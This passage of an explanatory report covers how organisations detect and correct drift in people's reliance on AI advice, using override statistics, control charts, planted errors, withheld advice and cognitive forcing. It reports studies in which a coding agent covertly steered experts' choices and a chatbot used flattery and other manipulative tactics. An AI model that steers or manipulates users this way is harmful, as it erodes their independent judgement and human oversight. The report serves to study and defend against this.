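A reviewer who has become less ready to reject recommendations can still recognise errors as well as before, but may fear blame for a wrong override. If a reviewer's sensitivity has fallen, they may be losing attention or skill. The override rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The formulas assume that the evidence for and against a recommendation follows normal curves of equal width. The estimates are unreliable if the log contains only a few wrong recommendations.

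### Four studies of clinicians

The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Campagner and colleagues instead applied their measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI that was right in 70% to 80% of cases, and then made a final decision.

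| | Endoscopy videos | Spinal X-rays | Heart traces (ECG) | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Changed their decision to agree with the AI | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

Automation bias is how likely clinicians were to give up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by how likely they were to keep the right answer. Self-anchoring bias is how likely they were to keep a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by how likely they were to correct it. For both measures, a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the right response.

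Agreement with the AI differed by only ten percentage points between the studies, but self-anchoring bias was about 35 times as high for MRI scans as for X-rays. The radiologists in the MRI study seldom accepted wrong advice, but they also seldom corrected their own mistakes when the advice was right. An employer who looked only at their 71% agreement rate could easily think they were using the AI.

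Much of that agreement would have occurred anyway. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing the advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If the radiologists' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would have agreed in about 67% of yes-or-no cases even if the advice had no influence. This is close to the actual rate and fits the finding that the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases.

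Campagner and colleagues also calculate an overall score for appropriate reliance, which was 0.28 for the MRI study and between 0.46 and 0.52 for the others. But clinicians get no credit for a case that they and the AI both got right from the start, unless the advice made them more confident. A skilled radiologist who is already sure of the right answer will therefore score badly on easy cases. The two bias measures are easier to interpret because they separate people's mistakes by type.

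The results differ greatly in precision. The X-ray study had 84 decisions, from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images, while the endoscopy study had about 12,000 pairs of decisions. Each study provides a single snapshot of its participants, so none can show whether clinicians' reliance changed with experience. Campagner and colleagues suggest calculating the same measures repeatedly over time.

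### Detecting a gradual fall

When someone tracks a measure every week, they need a rule to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. A simple control chart raises an alarm when one week is far from the usual level. It works well for sudden jumps but can miss a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum chart adds up small differences until they become hard to attribute to chance. For a fall in the override rate, the formula is

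S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + baseline − observed − k)

S(t), the running total in week t, starts at zero. Each week it changes by the baseline rate minus the observed rate, minus an allowance k for small differences. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of normal weeks doesn't delay a later alarm. The chart raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit h.

Suppose a team normally overrides 12% of recommendations, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from week to week. The employer sets k = 1 and h = 8. If the rate falls to 9% and stays there, the total grows by 12 − 9 − 1 = 2 each week.

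| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed override rate | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Running total S | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 (alarm) |

A simple chart with a limit three standard deviations below the baseline would raise an alarm only when the weekly rate fell below 6%. If the average rate were 9%, that would happen by chance in about one week in 15. The simple chart would take about 15 weeks on average to raise an alarm, compared with about five for the cumulative sum chart.

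The cumulative sum chart detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. If nothing changed and the weekly rates were independent and normally distributed, these settings would produce a false alarm about every six and a half years. That is tolerable for one team, but an employer with 100 such charts would get about 15 false alarms a year.

The method also needs enough decisions. If the team saw about 260 recommendations a week, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2 points. For one person who sees 30 a week, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, and the same settings would often raise false alarms. The employer would have to raise the allowance and limit, which would make the chart slower to detect a small change in one person's behaviour than in a whole team's.

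If the employer recalculates the baseline every month from recent data, a slow decline will lower the baseline as well, and the chart may never flag it. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it becomes outdated when the system improves. The employer can detect routine dismissal or micromanagement with a second chart that adds up rises instead of falls.

*Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes a version of the method that compares the prescribing of medical practices and larger local health bodies in the British health service with that of their peers. This filters out changes that affect everyone, such as those caused by a new national guideline, so it could also miss a habit that spreads everywhere at once. The researchers report that the method found changes they considered clinically important, but they had not formally assessed whether its alerts were useful.

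### Did the people change, or the cases?

An alarm shows that the rate has probably changed, but not why. Comparing similar groups of users can help separate the effect of an update from a change in behaviour. The cases and the setting can change as well. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, a small study at an English hospital, prescribers were less likely to override an alert about blood clots when it appeared outside ward rounds.

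Suppose doctors override an alert 80% of the time on ward rounds and 50% of the time elsewhere. If the share of alerts that appear on ward rounds rises from 40% to 70%, the overall override rate rises from 62% to 71%, even though no doctor has changed. To adjust for this, an analyst can calculate the rate separately for each setting and combine the rates using the original shares:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

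The adjusted rate stays at 62%, as it should. The same method works for case difficulty, warning severity or users' level of experience, as long as the log records them. But an analyst should not adjust for something that is part of the drift. If doctors start closing alerts faster because they have stopped reading them, adjusting for reading time would remove the change the analyst is looking for.

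A fault in the software can also change the override rate. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* used more than 51 million alert events from the first half of 2023 to find faulty alerts at one institution. Eleven of about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Three of the eleven showed a sharp increase over time and the other eight were stable. Doctors overrode both groups about 95% of the time on average, so the average rate did not show which alerts had changed.

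*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes earlier research in which six statistical methods all found known malfunctions in four clinical decision-support systems. A sudden change in how people respond to alerts is therefore a reason to inspect the software before blaming the staff.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Measures such as the catch rate depend on knowing which recommendations were wrong, which may not be known until later. The delay can make recent performance look better than it is. The log shows an error as soon as a reviewer corrects it, but an error that the reviewer accepts may come to light only when a customer complains or a patient gets worse.

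Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations in March. A reviewer catches 40. The other 60 get through, and 20 of them are discovered each month, starting in March.

| | End of March | End of April | End of May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Missed errors discovered so far | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Apparent catch rate | 67% | 50% | 40% |

If a manager compared the latest month with older ones, the reviewer would always seem to have just improved, so real drift could go unnoticed for months. A fairer comparison uses the same waiting period for every month, such as the catch rate measured 90 days after each decision.

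Some outcomes never become known, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released. An organisation can still ask experts to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those where the person accepted the advice. If it investigates only complaints and overrides, it will learn little about errors that people approved without noticing.

### Proposed warning signs

Several recent papers propose monitoring these signals continuously. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for three patterns among people who supervise AI agents:

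- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- People disagree with the agent less often as time passes or as its work becomes more complex.
- People stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

The most promising signs compare review time with an action's complexity and stakes, because careful reviewers should still spend longer on difficult or dangerous actions than on simple ones, even if practice makes them faster at everything. But an expert may recognise a dangerous command at a glance. Mitchell and colleagues propose these signs without testing whether they predict missed errors.

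*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including approval times, edit and rejection rates, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It argues that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the official policy states. A bank could therefore believe that a person controls every payment when the agent is effectively making the payments alone.

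Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes "reliance meters" that track acceptance rates, overrides and hesitation. They would trigger a safeguard when reliance exceeded a set level or rose faster than a set rate. Reliance could rise slowly for a long time without exceeding the limit on its rate of increase, and the limit on its level could penalise people for accepting advice that is nearly always right. Basir leaves both limits to be set as a matter of policy.

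*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes NANTE, a method that uses logs to measure how far a workforce has adopted an AI tool. It places each employee in one of five stages, from never having used the tool to using it continuously. To reach the upper stages, an employee must use the tool in at least six different weeks, have many long sessions and succeed in at least 55% of tasks. Young tested the method on simulated groups of 167 employees over 149 days, and it correctly identified all five kinds of simulated failure. But the thresholds and the simulated failures came from the same design process, and Young acknowledges that the test does not show whether the method would diagnose real employees correctly.

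NANTE measures whether people use a tool, but not whether they check its output. Young points out that a team letting more and more of an agent's work through without review would look excellent, with many completed tasks, few requests for help and no overrides. Successful delegation can also look like abandonment, because people who have set an agent to run automatically no longer need to start it themselves.

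Young suggests recording what happened to each piece of the agent's work: whether it went through without review, a person reviewed and accepted it, a person overrode it, the agent passed it to a person, or someone abandoned it. A fall in the share that people review could reveal rote acceptance, but in a system designed to work alone it might be a success. Young has not built this part, because many systems don't link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and there are no published figures on how often each outcome normally occurs. Even with these records, a reviewer who clicked "accept" without reading would count as having reviewed the work.

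### Monitoring without spying on staff

All these methods record how people work. Mitchell and colleagues call this a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. People can leave a file open while they do something else if their employer rewards longer reviews, or open the evidence without reading it if the employer counts how often they open it. The signals might then improve while the catch rate fell.

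Young proposes measuring only groups of at least 50 people, with at least 60 days of data. Young argues that individual scores would damage the trust on which honest data depend, and that works councils and privacy offices would rightly reject them. Under this rule, a team of fewer than 50 people could not be measured.

Group averages can also hide individuals who have stopped checking. Suppose 50 reviewers each normally override 12% of recommendations. If five of them start approving everything, the group's rate falls only to 10.8%. With the earlier settings and no random variation, the cumulative sum would grow by 0.2 a week and raise an alarm in week 41. If all 50 began overriding less often and the group's rate fell to 9%, the alarm would come in week five.

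An employer could make changes in a few people's behaviour easier to see, without naming anyone, by reporting how many people fall into each range of override rates as well as the average. A report that five of the 50 reviewers had overridden nothing in a month would reveal a change that barely affected the average. But in a small group, colleagues might guess who the five were, and the log still wouldn't show whether those five had received any wrong recommendations.

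## Which tests show whether people are still judging?

When a person and a system agree, even a detailed log doesn't show whether the person thought about the case. To find out, an organisation has to change the advice, or find cases where the advice differed for reasons unrelated to the case, and see whether the decisions change with it.

Testers can plant wrong recommendations, withhold the advice in some cases, vary which of two good options the system recommends, or compare cases on either side of a score's cut-off. Planted errors show whether people catch mistakes. The other tests mainly show how much the advice influences decisions, and people can have good reasons for giving it a lot of weight or very little.

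### Planting errors in airport baggage

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that someone inserts on purpose, and makes harmless, to see whether the reviewer notices. The closest established practice is threat image projection, used in airport baggage screening. Security officers almost never see a real bomb, and many X-ray machines therefore project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto the pictures of passengers' bags. British rules provide for this in cabin-baggage screening, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* by QinetiQ, which has supported the scheme for more than 20 years.

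*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to add one to the images of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspected the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, describes how screeners who miss a fake threat also find out, from a message that appears after a set time.

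The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, which made it possible to check whether the projected images were a useful test. Screeners who spotted more of the images also found more of the real items. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher on the images had about 46% higher odds of finding a real item. Compared with the average detection rate of 79% in these tests, that corresponds to about 85%. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

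### How many planted errors does it take?

Among the testers who saw planted dangerous commands in a coding agent, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after many prompts. Suppose an employer wants to know whether its own staff have declined that much between January and July. The number of planted errors it needs in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

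Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change when there was none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With 17% and 5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144 ≈ 103

The employer therefore needs about 100 planted errors in January and another 100 in July. Detecting a smaller fall, from 17% to 12%, would take about 770 in each period.

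A developer who gets one planted command a day would need about five months to see 100 of them. A team of 20 would need about a week, but the result would describe only the team as a whole. The same people should take part in both periods.

A small sample of planted errors is weak evidence about one person. Someone who still catches 17% of planted errors will miss all of the next ten about 16% of the time, and someone whose catch rate has fallen to 5% will miss all ten about 60% of the time. A score of zero out of ten is therefore a reason to look further, but a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

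Comparing people with one another is also hard. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. If a test with reliability r₁ becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training, and other researchers they cite consider 0.9 ideal. Buser and colleagues estimated that reaching 0.9 would take 357 images, nearly four times as many as for 0.7. The average screener saw 345 images in six months, which implies about 12,000 bags, and 52% of screeners saw fewer than 357. By the last six months, the number needed had risen to 728, which nobody reached,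 because screeners were catching so many of the images that their scores hardly differed.

Few judges, doctors or clerks handle 12,000 cases in six months, so most workplaces can use planted errors to check how a group is doing but can rarely use them to rank its members fairly.

### Keeping planted errors safe and believable

A planted error must not cause a real one. A hospital could have the software block a planted prescription if a doctor accepts it, then show the correct recommendation. The hospital would also need to stop a doctor who spotted the error from acting on it elsewhere, for example by phoning the pharmacy. In a court, a false risk score could affect someone's freedom before anyone corrected it, so it would be safer to plant errors in old or invented cases that judges review as an exercise.

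People are likely to resent tests that seem designed to catch them out. The airport's screeners knew that projected images were used to monitor their performance, but not which bags the images would appear in. An employer can likewise tell staff that tests take place without saying when. Trust is harder to keep when test scores have consequences. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

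Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners at one airport considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. At the airport Buser's team studied, screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so their scores on projected threats probably overstated how well they would detect a real one.

Test images become easier to recognise when they are repeated. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four images of each item from different angles. If the libraries had no items in common, they contained about 500 items, and a screener who saw 690 images a year would see the average item more than once a year. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from familiarity. An employer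 can reduce this problem by planting errors the system has made before and using each one only once. The employer can also have experts audit a sample of real decisions. If staff catch 60% of planted errors but only 20% of the natural errors the audit finds, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of errors when they are common. If a system errs once in 1,000 recommendations and the employer plants 20 more errors, reviewers see 21 times as many as usual, so they may be more watchful during a month of testing than for the rest of the year. Testing can also make staff less careful if they come to think of every threat as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the machine tells them it contained no projection.

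A test that plants errors must measure false rejections as well as catches, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The airport's machines counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags had harmless faults, such as an oversized bottle, so the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate. An office system could plant recommendations that experts have confirmed as correct and count how often people reject them. This would also show whether people dismiss recommendations routinely. For instance, a hospital could put a serious, correct warning in a simulated patient record and see whether doctors close it as quickly as they close false ones.

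### Withholding the advice

An organisation can see what people decide without the advice by hiding it in a random share of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the score Kentucky adopted in 2013, for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival and nobody else knew which number came next, so it was effectively random whether the judge received the score.

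Showing the score made little difference overall. In the first year's 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.8% of defendants on a signed promise to return when the score was hidden and 74.4% when it was visible. But opposite changes in different groups can cancel out in an average. When the score was visible, this rate was higher for women (84% versus 79%) and lower for men (72% versus 74%). Each raw difference could be due to chance, though Imai and colleagues found some further evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for risky men.

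A better test is therefore whether decisions move toward the recommendation, rather than whether they become harsher or more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to check this for 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. In the table, "release" means the judge required no cash bail. The last row follows from the other three.

| Share of all cases | Score withheld | Score shown |
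|---|---|---|
| Score recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Score recommended release, judge did not | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Score recommended against, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Score recommended against, judge did not | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 48.3% of cases when they saw it and 42.3% when they didn't. With almost 5,000 cases in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The score had some influence, almost all of it toward release, but most of the agreement would have occurred without it. A log of only the cases in which judges saw the score would have shown the 48.3% agreement, but not the 42.3% needed for comparison.

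Such an experiment can also show whether the advice improves decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) sets out a method for comparing a person alone, a person with advice and the advice alone. In its court data, replacing the judge with the risk score or with a language model of the time made decisions less accurate.

The Wisconsin and Utah figures don't show how the judges changed over the years. To measure such change, an organisation would have to keep withholding the advice in a small share of cases. In the invented example below, the system is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

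| | Agreement, advice shown | Agreement, advice withheld | Accuracy, advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Later, if people depend on it more | 92% | 68% | 80% |
| Later, if they have abandoned it | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Later, if they depend on it more and have lost skill | 92% | 62% | 70% |

Unlike planted errors, this test also shows how well people can still do the work alone (last column). But to detect that a 12-point influence has disappeared between two years, with the same error limits as before, an organisation needs about 440 cases with the advice and 440 without it in each year. If the advice raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, withholding it 440 times will cause about 22 extra mistakes. That may be acceptable for stock orders but not for cancer scans.

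The test can also understate the system's influence. The Public Safety Assessment uses only age and criminal history, so a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may learn to guess the score when it is withheld. Imai and colleagues report evidence from Dane County that showing the score in one case did not affect decisions in other cases. Such learning could matter more where people have used a system for ten years.

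### Asking for a judgement first

When withholding the AI's advice would be too dangerous, people can record their own decision before they see it. If judging a case independently takes four extra minutes, doing so in 5% of 2,000 cases adds less than seven hours of work.

But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, or come to doubt it, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment may have done. An organisation can check for such effects by randomly choosing the cases in which people judge first and comparing the final decisions with those in ordinary cases. Suppose people's final decisions agree with the advice 75% of the time when they judge first and 90% of the time otherwise. Their first answers then don't describe how they normally work, but the gap means that in about 15% of ordinary cases, they agree with the system only because they saw its answer before forming their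 own.

People may also put little effort into a first answer if they know that advice is coming. If the organisation can safely withhold advice in a few cases, it can detect this by comparing the accuracy of first answers with that of decisions made without advice.

### Varying the recommendation

Many decisions have no single right answer, so researchers can't plant an error in them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make these decisions themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in the underlying experiment, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by randomly varying the agent's recommendations.

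*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which 50 people with experience in causal analysis evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour, then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it. They had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and they could count each farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

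For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know about the coin toss.

The experts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin toss determined which option the agent favoured, so agreement would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Without the coin toss, the 86% could have meant only that the agent and the experts thought alike. On average, the experts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative.

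Some participants may have had no firm opinion, in which case they lost little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. But when participants had already taken a position and the agent argued against it, they switched 60% of the time.

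The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, about 17 points, which could be due to chance. Its indirect influence may have been larger. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone were used to predict the recommendations, and 82% of the predictions were correct, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Asking people about the agent's influence would have revealed little of this. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

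The agent in this experiment had instructions to take a side, and an ordinary agent might present both options more evenly. The experiment used only one task, with artificial data, and the participants were new to the subject. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The experiment was also a single session, so the 86% doesn't show whether people defer more after months of use.

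The result shows that the agent, rather than the expert's own judgement, settled most of these decisions. It doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, since both options were defensible. The agent's influence matters more if agents have consistent preferences, and they may. In a check without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A thousand analysts who each deferred to it could therefore all favour the same options, and a review that looked only for errors would not detect this.

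An employer could repeat this test every six months with decisions where it has no preference, such as which of two equally good suppliers to use. Staff should know such tests happen, even if they don't know when. The method isn't suitable where the person affected would care about the outcome. For example, it would be unfair to defendants if a court tossed a coin to decide whether to recommend jail, even in borderline cases.

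### Comparing cases around a cut-off

Stevenson and Doleac measured the influence of Virginia's risk score by comparing defendants just above and just below its cut-off. They also estimated the jump at the cut-off for individual judges to identify the courts where the score seemed to matter most.

In an invented example, two courts introduce the same score, which recommends release for defendants with up to 59 points and detention for those with 60 or more. The table shows the share of defendants just below and just above the cut-off whom judges detain.

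| | Court A, below | Court A, above | Jump | Court B, below | Court B, above | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 35% | 47% | 12 points | 35% | 47% | 12 points |
| Year 2 | 32% | 52% | 20 points | 38% | 44% | 6 points |
| Year 3 | 28% | 58% | 30 points | 41% | 42% | 1 point |

The overall share of borderline defendants who are detained hardly changes in either court. But the recommendation has a larger effect each year in court A and almost no effect in court B by the third year.

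The growing jump in court A suggests that its judges rely more on the score than they used to, but it doesn't prove over-automation. If the score predicts better than the judges do, following it more often could improve their decisions. Any rule with a cut-off will also treat some similar people differently. The jump may have grown because the judges compared the score with later outcomes and found that it predicted well, or because they stopped reading the files.

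The shrinking jump in court B could mean that judges have stopped using the score, or that they are looking at the number itself and not only the recommendation. Judges who look at the number may treat 59 and 60 alike but 20 and 90 very differently, so the jump would be close to zero even though they use the score more carefully than judges who look only at the recommendation. Withholding the score in some cases could tell these judges apart from those who ignore it.

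The comparison also depends on the two groups being alike. If officials know the cut-off, they may adjust a few answers on the form to keep defendants they sympathize with below it. An unusually high number of people with exactly 59 points would be a warning sign. Moving the cut-off changes which defendants are borderline, so jumps measured before and after the move aren't directly comparable.

Only cases near the cut-off count, so even a large court may have too few of them. Detecting court B's fall from 12 points to one would require about 620 cases on each side of the cut-off in each of the two years.

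### Choosing a test

| Test | Cost | Main risk | Drift it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | About 100 realistic errors per period for a large fall | An error escapes, or staff lose trust | Rote acceptance and, with planted right advice, routine dismissal |
| Withholding the advice | Hundreds of decisions without help | People lose good advice | Growing dependence, abandonment and loss of skill |
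| Judging first | A few minutes per case | The question changes how people decide | Giving up right answers, or ignoring good advice |
| Varying the recommendation | Finding decisions with two equally good options | Staff feel deceived | Growing deference where no answer is wrong |
| Comparing around a cut-off | Little, if the records exist | None to the cases, but easy to misread | Growing dependence and abandonment in borderline cases |

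The cut-off comparison is a good first test for a court or bank with years of scores on file, because it requires no change to anyone's work. A company with a coding agent usually has no score or cut-off, but it can plant harmless commands with little effort and collect 100 responses quickly. Hospitals may find it easiest to ask staff for their own judgement before showing them the AI's output in a small share of cases. Any of these results can be plotted on a cumulative sum chart to detect a slow decline without waiting for a yearly comparison.

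None of the tests measures micromanagement well. Planted errors may not distinguish someone who makes trivial corrections to every recommendation from someone who accepts everything, because both can miss the errors. The direct test is to apply a random share of the person's overrides, keep the system's recommendation for the rest, and compare the outcomes, much as Zalando did with its discounts. If the results are no better where the overrides were applied, the time spent on them was wasted.

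## What helps once drift has been found?

The right remedy depends on why people's use of the system has changed. If a reviewer notices errors but approves them because her employer punishes wrong overrides, a course on the weaknesses of AI won't help. If people check less because the system has improved, there may be nothing to fix. Researchers have mostly tested remedies for over-reliance, usually in a single session, so it is unclear whether these remedies can reverse a habit formed over months.

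There is less evidence on the other forms of drift. For needless overrides, Zalando's experiments suggest blocking only the kinds that tend to do badly, since blocking all overrides did not raise profits. If doctors routinely dismiss alerts, a hospital can start by fixing the few faulty alerts that cause a large share of the overrides. It should also tell doctors that those alerts have been fixed.

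### Making people judge first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One forcing function made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it.

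| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing also did not reliably change overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the AI was right, so forcing may have led them to reject some good advice.

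Later experiments have had mixed results on whether people should make their own judgement before seeing advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge simulated defendants and found that wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it first. In the heart-sound trial, judging first showed no sign of helping. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

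The AI in that trial scored almost 90% on its own, so doctors had much to gain from following it. We can therefore learn little from the result about how to catch a system's mistakes. Doctors who judged first also pasted their answers into the AI, and these answers seem to have influenced its supposedly independent opinion. An organisation that wants two independent judgements should hide the person's answer from the AI as well.

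Requiring people to answer questions about the AI's plan has done no better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and a third group had to do both. None of these groups over-relied on the AI significantly less than people who just clicked a button to proceed. The question about assumptions worked better than the one about failure, so the choice of question may matter.

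A simple warning may work better than requiring extra effort. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. People without warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% of those who were warned when the chatbot used a tactic. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the reduction was no longer reliable. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which requiring extra effort failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental-health emergencies.

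According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefit more from cognitive forcing, but they may already be the least likely to accept advice by rote. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Buçinca's participants disliked the interventions. It also includes a warning that users of everyday products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, so forcing meant to reduce rote acceptance could lead people to stop using the system.

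### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Another approach is to give people the AI's information without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people check facts in cases where the AI was unsure. The kinds of assistance that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not raise overall accuracy. Showing only the evidence and search results helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that the evidence was sometimes sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

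The wording of advice can matter in a similar way. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased.

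De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested whether partial explanations would make people think harder about an AI's suggestions for finding the shortest route or correcting a text. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, a full explanation may make errors easy to see, so checking takes less effort.

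Hiding the system's verdict can also deprive reviewers of good advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court cases that a defendant may lose by not responding. People without the assistant were less accurate than the assistant on every legal requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most, but not all, of its mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad. An organisation should therefore judge a remedy by its effect on all decisions, including those where the system was right.

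It may be possible to divide the work so that people never see the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's top two answers to difficult questions raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by five points, which could be due to chance. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, showed no such gap. But even people who saw wrong answers did no worse than those working without help, so the gap alone doesn't show that the advice did harm.

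### Training, feedback and practice

Training can include cases where the system fails. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered some of the aid's failures during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. But the training did not eliminate insufficient checking, and an experiment this small can't show how long the benefit lasts.

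General training about biases is less reliable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training reduced mental-health professionals' diagnostic errors on test cases, and another study in which it did not reduce medical students' errors. Neither study involved AI advice. Practice with a particular system's failures may help more, because it shows people what to look for.

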